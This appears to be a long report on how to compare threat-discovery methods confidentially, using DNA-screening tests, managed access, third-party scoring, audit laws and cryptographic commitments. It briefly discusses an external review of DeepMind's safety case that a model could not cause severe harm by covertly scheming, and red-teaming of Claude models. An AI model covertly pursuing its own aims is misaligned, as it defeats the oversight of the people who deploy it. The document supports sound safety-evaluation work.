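A program that is always right scores 1, one that guesses scores about 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. With equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, a program that correctly classifies 75% of each scores 0.5, and one that correctly classifies 90% of each scores 0.8.

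On 50-nucleotide fragments of the rewritten sequences (nucleotides are the letters of the DNA code), the four programs scored from about 0.5 to 0.8. These results were not as good as the programs' earlier results on natural dangerous sequences of the same length, in a comparison based on a dataset from NIST, the American standards institute. Two programs did well on the rewritten fragments without further changes, and new versions of the other two did better than the earlier ones.

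A single number such as this protects some information, because it doesn't show which kind of mistake a program makes. Two very different programs can have the same score:

| | Dangerous sequences flagged, out of 100 | Harmless sequences flagged, out of 100 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 60 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Program 2 | 100 | 40 | 0.65 |

An attacker would want to know which supplier uses program 1, because it misses 40 dangerous sequences. Program 2 misses none, but its false alarms would waste its users' time. Wittmann and colleagues published this distinction, stating that one provider's original program missed too many dangerous sequences and another's raised too many false alarms, but they identified the programs only by labels of the form "Provider N, Tool X". Tool A is a provider's original program and Tool B is its newer one.

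The score also depends on the proportion of dangerous sequences in the test. A program that correctly classifies 95% of the dangerous sequences and 95% of the harmless ones would score 0.90 on a test with equal numbers of each, and 0.83 on the mix in this study. If only one sequence in 10,000 were dangerous, the same program would score 0.04, because false alarms would far outnumber real detections. Dangerous orders are very rare in practice. In a story carried by WBHM, Twist said it had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. The range of 0.5 to 0.8 is useful for comparing the four programs, but it doesn't predict how any of them would perform on a supplier's real orders.

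### What readers could and could not check

Readers of the follow-up can check much of its reasoning because Wittmann and colleagues published the formula, the number of sequences, the rules for choosing and cutting them, and charts of the results for each labelled program. The rules allowed a rewritten sequence into the dangerous set only if at least three of the four programs in the earlier study had flagged the whole sequence. The follow-up therefore left out the sequences that had been hardest to detect, and the programs might have done worse on those. Readers can also see that the providers developed some of the newer programs in response to the first results, so those programs' scores may partly reflect tuning to the test, as with a public benchmark.

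Without access to the restricted data, readers can't recalculate the scores, look for mislabeled sequences, or see whether the ranking would change if the researchers had chosen different proteins. They also can't tell which product each number refers to, though the author list offers clues about who the providers are, because some authors work for companies that make screening software.

One argument for keeping the names secret is security. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. It argues that incomplete screening can still work well if outsiders don't know which suppliers screen. An attacker who could link a weak program to the suppliers that use it would have a similar advantage to one who knew which suppliers don't screen.

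The labels are less helpful to a supplier that wants to buy a program. Wittmann and colleagues describe the wide range of scores as a risk for suppliers choosing between tools, but a supplier can't avoid the weakest product if it knows only the product's number. The labels may also protect that product from criticism. A custodian comparing threat-discovery methods would likewise have to choose between naming the method developers, which would show attackers what each method misses, and using labels, which would leave AI developers unable to tell which method to use.

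The study's authors included staff of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, and of the two suppliers that took part in the ricin test. Nobody else could have updated the programs, but their involvement means readers have to rely partly on people with a stake in the results.

### Managed access through IBBIS

The team left some details out of the manuscript they sent to *Science*, and the reviewers asked for them. Horvitz and his colleagues then worked out a managed-access system for the data with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, and the journal accepted it. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* describes this as the first time, to the company's knowledge, that a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access as a way to manage an information hazard.

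Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want to do with the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes nondisclosure terms. IBBIS gives unsuccessful applicants its reasons and lets them reply. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead and one of the study's authors, says most people with a recognised employer and a good reason should get access.

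The team ranked the restricted material by how much it would help someone who wanted to do harm. The rewritten protein sequences would help somewhat, and they would help more with a record of which ones the programs had caught. The team also worried about the code, because anyone who had it could generate new sequences without building the system. A custodian of a comparison of methods could use a similar order, starting with harm pathways, then pathways marked with the methods that missed them, then any method that a stranger could rerun.

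The team decided which items to restrict by asking whether publishing each one would add to the risk from what was already public. This allowed them to include in the *Science* article a good deal of information that they had left out of the preprint. Alexanian recalls that people who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design found the paper more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained data.

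Managed access could have helped in the botulinum case, where other laboratories needed the withheld sequence to find the mistake. But a vetted researcher who finds that the judges mislabelled a sequence may be able to tell the public only that an error exists, because the agreement forbids showing the sequence. IBBIS also employs one of the study's authors, so an applicant who wants to challenge the results has to request access from an organisation that helped produce them. The expert committee may reduce this problem.

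The arrangement also took a long time to set up. Microsoft Research quotes Wittmann as saying that the software makers fixed the first weakness within a week or two and that the team wrote a paper within a month. The team then spent one and a half to two years deciding what to publish and how. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system indefinitely. The rules allow material to be released once the danger has passed, or transferred to another organisation if IBBIS closes. Later teams should be able to move faster by copying these rules. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) applies the same general approach to biological AI software itself.

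### How totals can give findings away

Publishing only counts doesn't necessarily avoid these problems, because a detailed table of counts can reveal the outline of a finding. In the earlier example, method A produced 20 mild and 4 serious findings, and method B produced 10 mild and 8 serious ones. If both methods were used to look for ways an AI agent could break into computer networks, the custodian might break the counts down by the type of organisation attacked.

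| | A: mild | A: serious | B: mild | B: serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 9 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Banks | 7 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Water companies | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 20 | 4 | 10 | 8 |

An attacker who reads the row for water companies learns that an AI agent has a serious way into their networks, and that method B finds it but method A doesn't. He can run method B on water companies alone until it finds something serious. He also knows that any water company relying on method A has probably missed the problem.

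The 1 is dangerous because it is surprising as well as small. An attacker already expects hospitals to have serious weaknesses, so he learns little from the 4 in their row. A count of 4 for a type of organisation that nobody had thought of attacking would help him more than a count of 1 for hospitals. A simple rule based on size, such as hiding every count below five, would also remove 10 of the 12 counts above the totals.

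Hiding only the 1 wouldn't work either, because anyone can subtract the other two serious counts from method B's serious total (8 − 4 − 3 = 1). If the custodian also hides the 3 for banks, the attacker knows only that the two hidden counts add up to 4. But if she has published elsewhere that method B found three threats to water companies in all, he can subtract the two mild ones and get 1 again. To prevent that, she would have to hide method B's mild and serious counts for both banks and water companies. The number of serious threats to water companies could then be anything from 0 to 3, so the attacker wouldn't know whether there were any.

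The custodian could instead merge parts of the table:

| What she merges | What readers see | What they can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and water companies | A: 11 mild, 2 serious; B: 6 mild, 4 serious | Only method B found a serious threat to water companies |
| Mild and serious findings | Water companies: A has 4, B has 3 | Method B's smaller number includes the only serious threat |

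In the first case, readers lose the best evidence that method B can find something the other method can't. In the second, a water company would probably choose the wrong method. Merging the two methods' counts would be worse still, because readers would lose the comparison while the attacker would still see one serious threat to water companies.

Revising the published totals can leak information too. Suppose the custodian publishes them in March and revises them in June, when method B's serious findings fall from 8 to 7 because someone has fixed a flaw. An attacker can look through the software updates released in those three months for one that affects the organisations in the table, then attack those that haven't installed it. The custodian could reduce this risk by revising the totals only once a year, or by waiting until most organisations have installed the update.

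### Waiting for a fix

Delay is often better than merging for repairable flaws, because the custodian can eventually publish the finding in full. The Frontier Model Forum would let researchers share a model's weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. The DNA-screening team followed the example of computer security researchers, who usually keep a new flaw secret until a repair is available. Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that the team modelled its response on the emergency teams that handle such flaws. While working in secret, the team decided whom to tell by asking whether the person had the skills and tools to repeat the experiment within a few hours, since keeping such a person out would achieve little.

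They told members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of DNA suppliers, about the weakness and the updates around July 2024, and told the public that December. The repair was still incomplete, with a mean detection rate of 97%, and a custodian who waited for a perfect fix might never publish.

A fixed period has the opposite problem, because some biological threats will still have no remedy after 12 months. If the custodian releases such a finding anyway, she only postpones the harm. If she makes an exception for unfixed threats, the delay again depends on the results. Suppose method A finds mostly software flaws that take two months to fix, and method B finds mostly biological threats that take years. For a long time, the public would see many of A's successes and almost none of B's, even if B were the better method.

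Delay also makes a comparison less useful to people who have to choose a method now. James Diggans of Twist, who co-wrote the DNA-screening study, says its design tools were two years old when it was published, and he would like the test repeated every six months. Threat-discovery methods that use language models would probably become outdated at least as quickly. The custodian could publish the methods' scores immediately and release each finding once it is safe. Readers could then recheck part of the ranking later, but only with the findings that someone had fixed, and the findings still secret might favour a different method.

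## Scoring by a trusted third party

Readers who can't check a ranking themselves could rely on a third-party scorer, a body independent of the methods' developers that sees the findings and publishes only scores. Readers still have to trust the scorer, but they need less trust if it makes most of its decisions before anyone knows which method those decisions will favour.

### A protocol for a confidential comparison

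Suppose a scorer wants to compare two methods on 20 AI agents that companies use in hospitals, banks and laboratories. Method A is STPA, the structured analysis of commands and feedback. Method B is prompting a language model for lists of threats.

The scorer begins by publishing a register entry that lists the versions of both methods, the number of systems and analysts, the rule for matching findings, the weight of a serious finding relative to a mild one, and the rule for deciding which method did better on each system. None of this is hazardous to publish, and if the scorer later abandons the trial, outsiders will know that a result is missing. The entry is inadequate if it is vague, such as when the scorer promises to "take severity into account" without giving the weights.

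Both teams then receive the same budget and the same description of each system. The description needs a lot of detail, because two teams that filled gaps in it differently would be searching for different threats. Six outside reviewers found such gaps when they examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that they could not tell whether the argument covered the language model alone or also its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

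Even a complete description can favour one team. If it includes a diagram of who controls what, much of an STPA analyst's work is already done. Equal budgets can also be misleading, because a sum that pays two engineers for a month would buy more language-model output than anyone could check. The scorer should therefore limit how many findings each team may submit.

The teams hand in sealed lists by a deadline, and the scorer opens them at the same time so that neither team can copy the other. People can later check that nobody changed a list by using a published commitment, which is a cryptographic value that fixes a text while keeping it secret. Sealing doesn't help if a consultant has worked for both teams.

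An editor who takes no part in the scoring rewrites every finding in one format and removes signs of which method produced it. Without this step, an assessor who saw the phrase "unsafe control action" would know that the finding came from STPA. The editor may accidentally cut the one condition that makes a pathway work, so each team should approve the new wording of its own findings. To test whether the editing hid the methods, the scorer can ask the assessors to guess which of two methods produced each of 40 findings. About 20 correct guesses, the number expected by chance, would suggest that it did, while 34 would suggest that it didn't. The scorer can safely publish the number of correct guesses.

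The editor also merges duplicates under the registered rule. If both teams report the same pathway, the assessors mark it once and both teams get the same score for it. But if one team's version is much vaguer than the other's, merging them would give the vaguer team credit for the other's work. In that case, the editor should keep both versions and let the assessors decide whether each is specific enough to count.

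Two qualified assessors then score every finding separately. Suppose there are 1,000 findings and each assessor misjudges the validity of one in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both are right about 810 findings, they disagree about 180, and both are wrong about 10. A single assessor would have made 100 unnoticed mistakes. If the two trained in the same laboratory and share its assumptions, they will agree more often but also make more of the same mistakes.

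The assessors try to settle the 180 disputes by exchanging written reasons, and a third assessor decides the cases that remain. A senior assessor may pressure a junior one into agreeing, so the scorer should record the original marks and publish how many changed. Some disputes will have no answer because nobody can safely test the pathway. The scorer should count these separately and check whether the winner would change if all of them were decided the other way.

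Each developer gets a short period to challenge the marks on its own findings. The scorer then publishes the results promised in the register entry. A developer that expects to lose may try to withdraw before publication, so both developers should give up that right in writing at the start.

Finally, after the first scorer has fixed its marks, a second body picks a random sample of findings and re-scores them. If it re-scores 50 findings and disagrees on five, the disagreement rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 22%. That is precise enough to expose a careless scorer but not to confirm a narrow win, so the second body should also re-score every system on which a single finding decided the winner.

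### Why 20 systems are often too few

Suppose method A does better on 14 of the 20 systems and method B on the other six. If the methods were equally good, each system would be like a coin toss, and 20 tosses have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible outcomes. Method A wins at least 14 times in 60,460 of them, and method B does so in another 60,460. The chance of a result at least this lopsided is therefore 120,920/1,048,576, or about 0.12, which is the p-value of a two-sided sign test. For a result of 15 to 5, the p-value is about 0.04.

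Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. A score of 15 to 5 meets that standard and 14 to 6 doesn't, so one changed mark on one system could decide the outcome. A score of 14 to 6 also doesn't show that the methods are equally good, because the 95% interval for method A's true share of wins runs from 46% to 88%.

Ties make a difference between the methods harder to detect because the sign test excludes them. If the methods tie on six systems and one method wins on 11 of the other 14, the p-value is 0.06.

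The table shows how often a trial of 20 systems would detect a real advantage for method A, and how many systems the scorer would need for an 80% chance of detecting it. The last column assumes the methods produce 30 and 20 candidates per system, as in the first worked example, and two assessors each spend an hour on every candidate.

| Share of systems on which A is really better | Chance that A wins at least 15 of 20 | Systems needed for an 80% chance | Assessors' hours for that many systems |
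|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | About 200 | 20,000 |
| 70% | 42% | About 50 | 5,000 |
| 80% | 80% | About 20 | 2,000 |

Even 2,000 hours is about a year of full-time work for one person, and few people have both the expertise and the clearance to do it. A small confidential trial will therefore often fail to distinguish between two methods, even when one is clearly better.

Findings about the same system by the same analyst tend to succeed or fail together, so treating the 1,000 findings as separate trials would make the p-value much too small.

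A better way to save work is to ask each team for only its five most important findings per system. The assessors would then need 20 hours per system and could cover 100 systems in 2,000 hours. A method that is really better on 70% of systems would show a significant lead about 98% of the time. However, this trial would compare the methods' best findings and show little about how thoroughly each method searches. The systems would also have to differ substantially, since ten versions of one banking agent would all produce nearly the same result.

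### Two comparisons of DNA-screening software

Makers and users of DNA-screening software have tried several parts of this protocol. They compared programs that label DNA sequences, which is a much narrower task than discovering threats.

*Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* (Wheeler, Bartling and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot that an industry working group ran between March and September 2023. Four software makers each ran their own program on sequences from a group of viruses, a bacterium and a group of fungi. They had no answer key, so they built one from the programs' results. They classed a sequence as one to flag if at least one program flagged it and none cleared it, and as harmless if at least two cleared it and none flagged it. When one program flagged a sequence that another cleared, the working group discussed it.

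The programs gave consistent results for all the viral sequences, 98.4% of the fungal ones and 88.9% of the bacterial ones. However, nearly five-sixths of the consistent fungal results, and more than a third of the bacterial ones, were for sequences that no program had enough evidence to flag or clear. Two assessors of harm pathways could similarly agree on most findings because neither knows enough to judge them, so the scorer should report such cases separately from real agreement. They are also slow to resolve. Wheeler and colleagues estimate that investigating one sequence by hand can take several hours.

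The standards institute NIST wrote its own answer key for a later test, described in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025). The test used 499 fragments of disease-related genes from regulated bacteria and viruses and 500 from organisms not known to cause disease, all shuffled, with numbers in place of their names. Four developers ran their own programs on the set, and NIST ran two more. The article names the six programs but labels their results only with letters in random order.

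| Program | Dangerous fragments missed | Harmless fragments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| B | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| C | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| D | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| E | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| F | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With this many fragments, the test could distinguish between some of the programs. Program E missed about 24 dangerous fragments and program F missed one, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. But program B missed 17, and the difference between it and program E could easily be due to chance.

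All six programs matched NIST's label on 923 of the 999 fragments. On 72 of the other 76, only one program's result differed from the label. Laird and colleagues traced most of the differences to the programs' definitions, databases and thresholds. For example, more than half of the harmless fragments that a program flagged came from a common laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which has dangerous relatives. Judges of harm pathways would probably disagree more often, because they would face broader questions, such as whether a pathway counts if it needs a stolen password.

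The NIST team chose its pass mark after seeing the results. It required programs to detect 95% of dangerous fragments and classify 75% of all fragments correctly, because every program tested could do this. Program E just met the detection threshold, at 95.2%. This may be a sensible minimum for DNA suppliers, but it can't show which program is best. Several of the programs' developers also co-wrote the article. A scorer comparing threat-discovery methods should fix the winning margin in the register entry and keep the developers out of the analysis.

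NIST also planned to issue new test sets every month and to include extra fragments that don't count towards the score, without suppliers being able to tell which ones are scored. These precautions make it harder to tune a program to the test. They would take much more work in a comparison of threat-discovery methods, because a team might spend days analysing a system that isn't scored.

### Agreeing on the rules before the scores

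The pilot group later grew into the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which includes software makers, DNA suppliers, policymakers and scientists. Its main task was to define a "sequence of concern", meaning one that should make a supplier check the customer. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (Alexanian, Beal and colleagues, 2026) reports that members ran four programs on about 1.1 million sequences. The programs' combined results settled whether to flag or clear 80.5% of them, but only 52.8% of those from the pathogens and toxins themselves. In 4.4% of all cases, one program flagged a sequence that another had cleared.

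The members then wrote a rubric, a set of rules for deciding which sequences to flag. Anyone in the consortium can propose a change, but the proposal must include the scientific evidence for any judgement about risk. After discussion and revision, the members get a week's notice and then a week to vote. Anyone who votes against the change must give a specific technical reason.

In 11 months the members made 23 proposals and withdrew one. They passed 18 of the other 22 unanimously. Each of the remaining four received one vote against, from a member who wanted more time, further discussion, or a small change of wording. The new rules reduced disputes over sequences from controlled viruses by 44.3%, but total disputes by only 10.7%, because the members had concentrated on viruses that could cause a pandemic. Roughly 43,000 sequences remained in dispute.

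Alexanian and colleagues warn that agreement between programs doesn't prove the programs are right. The software makers helped write the rules and then updated their programs to follow them, so scores on the consortium's own test sets should rise even if the programs get no better at stopping attackers. In a comparison of threat-discovery methods, people who have no method in the trial should write the rules.

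Written rules may also settle fewer disputes about harm pathways than about DNA, because harm pathways vary much more. The same genes appear in thousands of DNA sequences, so the members could settle many cases at once by deciding that ribosomal RNA genes, which nearly all living things need, are harmless. A rubric could still settle general questions about harm pathways in advance, including the one about the stolen password.

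### When the government holds the secrets

Most of the sequences in these tests came from public databases. Much of the relevant knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified, so Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. Anthropic says NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming its models in a secure environment. The agency then wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to see it.

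Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as worrying or harmless. By August 2025 the company had begun using it on a limited share of conversations, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). To test the classifier without exposing users' conversations, Anthropic wrote more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.

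Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right on 96.2% of all prompts. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were worrying. If the test used 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless prompts could still have flagged none of them by chance. In real use, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East.

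The arrangement shows that a government agency can keep dangerous knowledge to itself while a company publishes scores that depend on it. But the test covered only one classifier, and Anthropic improved it between rounds and published the results itself. Anthropic also gave no figures for the findings from the year of red-teaming, the part most like threat discovery. To compare two methods in this way, the NNSA would have to score both sets of findings and publish the result itself.

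### Choosing the scorer

Few organisations have the clearance, expertise and independence to score hazardous findings, and each kind of candidate has its own weaknesses.

| Candidate | Clearance | Expertise | Independence | Danger of holding the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency or AI institute | Can handle classified material | Strong on weapons, less certain on new AI systems | No need for developers' fees, but may favour national companies or want to use the flaws | Good security, but a prime target for foreign spies |
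| Standards body | Varies | Strong on test design, often needs outside specialists | Little commercial interest, but may rely on industry to help write the test | May have little experience with hazardous secrets |
| Non-profit | Usually only for a few staff, if any | Can be deep in one field | May depend on a few donors or have worked with a developer | Often a small security budget |
| Commercial auditor | Can hire cleared staff | Strong on records and procedures, must hire specialists in the hazard | The developer is usually the client | Findings from many clients may end up in one firm |

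The DeepMind review shows that outsiders can challenge a developer's safety argument but may lack access to its internal documents. The reviewers came from two non-profits and a university, and spent about four person-months on one published argument. DeepMind had argued that a model would need to be as good at concealment as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The reviewers countered with the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers without any concealment. They also worked out their own harm pathways, but couldn't compare them with any internal hazard analysis DeepMind might have done, because DeepMind had not published one. A non-profit scoring a confidential comparison would need a contract that guaranteed access to such documents.

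Any scorer creates a new danger by putting the best findings of two methods in one place. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar problem with central databases of dangerous DNA. Most of the individual sequences may already be public, but a well-organised collection could help someone build AI tools for designing viruses. Rose and colleagues cite the computer-security principle that only people who strictly need access should have it, but found little agreement on how to apply it to such databases.

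The scorer could reduce the danger by destroying each system's findings after scoring them, but then the second body would have nothing to re-score. Sending the second body a copy would create another place from which the findings could be stolen. It would be safer for the second body's assessors to re-score the findings in the building where they are kept.

The work could also be divided between organisations. A standards body could publish the register entry, set the budgets and calculate the results without seeing any findings. Cleared specialists at a government laboratory could do the scoring, and a non-profit with a few cleared staff could re-score the sample on site. A dishonest or careless laboratory would then be more likely to be caught, although it might still refuse access to the findings it most wanted to keep secret.

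The third party should repeat the scoring as the methods change. Rose and colleagues criticised the main association of DNA suppliers for checking its members' screening only when they joined.

### Pledges and audit laws in late 2026

Companies and lawmakers have recently given outside evaluators a larger role. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. Such evaluators might see findings that are withheld from everyone else outside the company, but a promise to admit them doesn't oblige a company to run two discovery methods on the same system or to let anyone publish the result.

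Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on site. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report.

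These rules would suit a third-party scorer, but the audit has a different purpose. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework with the required contents, followed it, and met its other duties under the same section of the law. A developer could pass with a discovery method that misses most threats, as long as it used the method it had described. An auditor with several clients might see results from several methods, but those results would come from different systems, and the auditor would probably have to keep them confidential.

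California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers. Auditors may not seek a job with a client during an audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the summary of the final law mentions only the ban during the audit. The summary does not mention comparing discovery methods.

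Another California law, SB 813, comes closer. It takes effect in January 2027 and creates a voluntary system of independent organisations that assess AI models. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, says one of the law's aims is to identify effective ways to evaluate AI systems. State officials could pursue that aim by commissioning a trial of rival discovery methods, but the office's list of aims does not mention one.

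## Cryptographic ways to check findings without showing them

A scorer that holds two teams' secret findings is a target for thieves, and outsiders can't tell whether it changed a list after seeing the scores. Cryptography can reduce both problems. Most of the techniques rely on a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, but changing a single letter produces a very different one. With a well-designed function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its hash or to find two texts with the same hash.

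A team can use a hash to hide a finding until the team reveals it, or to let others check whether they have found the same thing. These aims conflict because an attacker can use the same check to test millions of guesses.

### Commitments to undisclosed flaws

Suppose the library's red-teamers find in March that the assistant accepts a claimed family tie as proof of identity, and they want to be able to prove in June that they already knew. In March they write the finding down, add a long random number, and publish a hash of the two as a commitment. In June they publish the finding and the number, and anyone can hash them again and compare the result with the published hash.

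The random number stops a rival from hashing a few hundred likely flaws and seeing whether one matches. If the number is 128 bits long, the rival would have to try each guess with about 3 × 10³⁸ possible numbers.

In a confidential comparison, each team could publish at the deadline a separate commitment for every finding. If someone later fixes one of the flaws, the team can open the commitment for that flaw and leave the rest closed. A single hash of the whole list would hide the number of findings, but the team would have to reveal all the findings at once.

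Anthropic has made such commitments for software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described flaws that the company's new model had found. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them, so the researchers withheld most of the details and published hashes of some reports and attack programs. They promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page still listed all 15 hashes without the documents, and whether the company has published any since is unconfirmed. The page groups the hashes under headings such as "Lock screen bypass on smart phone", which creates a small attention hazard.

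Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of hashes, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November according to Anthropic (2026). Until the company has notified a program's maintainers, an entry shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic has now revealed the documents behind some entries. For example, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-YMN2QG55 · libjxl* (2026) records a critical flaw in libjxl, an image-handling library. It gives a commitment date of 7 May and a reveal date of 8 July, a week after the patch, and includes the original document so anyone can recompute the hash.

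A matching hash does not prove that Anthropic had the document on 7 May. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger first appeared on 22 May. Anthropic acknowledges that its commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the hashes. To prove a date, a team should send its hash to a third party that records when it arrived, such as the standards body that publishes the register entry.

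Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into each hash, including the flaw's location, a description and the steps to reproduce it, but mentions no random number. Leaving one out is probably safe here, because nobody is likely to guess a long technical report word for word, but it would be unsafe for a finding that consists of a few codes.

### Hashmarks, a hashed answer key

A hashed answer key leaves out the secret number so that people can test their guesses. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed using one to measure what AI models know about subjects such as bioterrorism. An ordinary exam comes with a public list of correct answers, which on this subject would be a handbook for attackers. Bricman's protocol has four steps:

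1. Each expert writes questions with short answers, hashes every answer together with its question, and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions without the hashes. The experts answer those they can, hash their answers in the same way and return them.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered or for which the hashes disagree.
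4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions in plain text with the hashed answers.

A developer can put the questions to a model, hash its replies and count how many match the hashed answers, without the auditor ever seeing an answer. Hashing each answer together with its question stops an attacker from preparing one table of hashed answers and using it on every question. Bricman also recommends a slow hash function, set so that each guess takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor.

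The answers have to be hard to guess and unambiguous. In the cheese example, if an expert answered "Penicillium roqueforti" and a model answered "P. roqueforti", their hashes wouldn't match and the model would get no credit.

An examiner with a secret list of known threats could publish a similar key, and developers could then measure their methods' recall themselves. Bricman points out that the protocol doesn't prevent developers from lying about the result. The visible questions also create an attention hazard. Bricman suggests hiding the sensitive questions among many harmless ones, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions concern serious threats, a model could score 90% while getting all of those questions wrong.

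Bricman hoped that zero-knowledge proofs would eventually solve the problem of false reports. Such a proof would let a developer show, without revealing a particular model, that it had achieved a stated score. He considered the tools immature in 2023. Later projects on confidential AI testing have instead used secure hardware, which can hide the questions as well as the answers.

### Why harm pathways are a poor fit

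Two teams will rarely describe the same harm pathway in the same words, so their hashes usually won't match. Software that compares meanings can't compare the hashes, because it needs the original text.

The teams could hash codes from a fixed schema instead. Suppose the schema has six fields, such as the type of target, the weakness and the missing safeguard, with 20 options in each. Two teams that choose the same six options get the same hash. But an attacker can try all 20⁶ = 64 million combinations. If each guess takes a core one minute, this would take one core about 122 years, or 10,000 cores about four and a half days. At a rental price of three cents per core-hour, the search would cost about $32,000.

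| What the attacker tries | Guesses | One core | 10,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination of six fields | 64 million | 122 years | 4.4 days |
| The likeliest 1% | 640,000 | 1.2 years | 64 minutes |
| Every combination of seven fields | 1.28 billion | 2,400 years | 89 days |

The second row matters because many combinations make no sense, and an attacker could use a language model to try the plausible ones first. Bricman warns about this kind of attack on answer keys. These times cover the whole search, and on average the attacker would reach a given finding halfway through.

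If the custodian hashes only the codes, an attacker can uncover every finding with one search. Adding a different public label to each finding before hashing would force the attacker to search separately for each one. For method A's 24 valid findings, the full search on 10,000 cores would then take 107 days instead of four and a half. A slower hash function would also slow the attacker, but it would delay honest users by the same factor.

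Adding fields makes findings harder to guess but also makes honest matches less reliable. If two teams describing the same threat choose the same option in each field 90% of the time, independently across fields, their descriptions match completely in 53% of cases with six fields and 48% with seven. The custodian would then miss about half of the real overlap, which would badly distort a capture-recapture estimate.

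### Private matching in SecureDNA

Private matching lets two parties find out which items they share without showing each other the rest. SecureDNA, a free system for screening DNA orders, does this on a large scale. A company that makes DNA wants to know whether an order contains a controlled sequence, but the order may be a customer's trade secret. The list of controlled sequences has to stay secret too, because an attacker who knew which sequences the system screens for could evade it.

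*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary hashes would fail because SecureDNA compares pieces of DNA short enough for either side to guess. SecureDNA therefore uses a hash that depends on a secret key, held by separate key servers. The DNA synthesis company needs the servers' help to hash each piece, but must not reveal the piece to them.

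In a simplified version of the calculation, the company turns a piece of DNA into a number h, picks a random number r and sends hʳ to a key server. The server raises this to the power of its secret key k and returns hʳᵏ. The company then takes the r-th root, which leaves hᵏ, the keyed hash. The calculation uses a number system in which nobody can practically work out r or k from the results. It keeps h secret from the server and k secret from the company. The company sends hᵏ to a database of keyed hashes made from controlled sequences, and the database returns any matches.

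The key servers also limit how many requests they answer, so nobody can test every possible piece. SecureDNA protects the key by splitting it between five servers, any three of which can do the calculation together, and changing it every week or two. A thief would have to break into three servers between changes.

Baum and colleagues ran the system on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces that companies had already made. It missed none of the controlled sequences in the sample and raised 30 false alarms, or about one for every 5,000 orders.

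A scorer could adapt the system to count the overlap between two lists of coded findings without being able to read either list. If the key servers answered 1,000 requests a day, an attacker would need about 175 years to test all 64 million codes. This protection would fail if the operators of three servers colluded. The scorer would also learn the length of each list, much as SecureDNA reveals the length of an order to its database.

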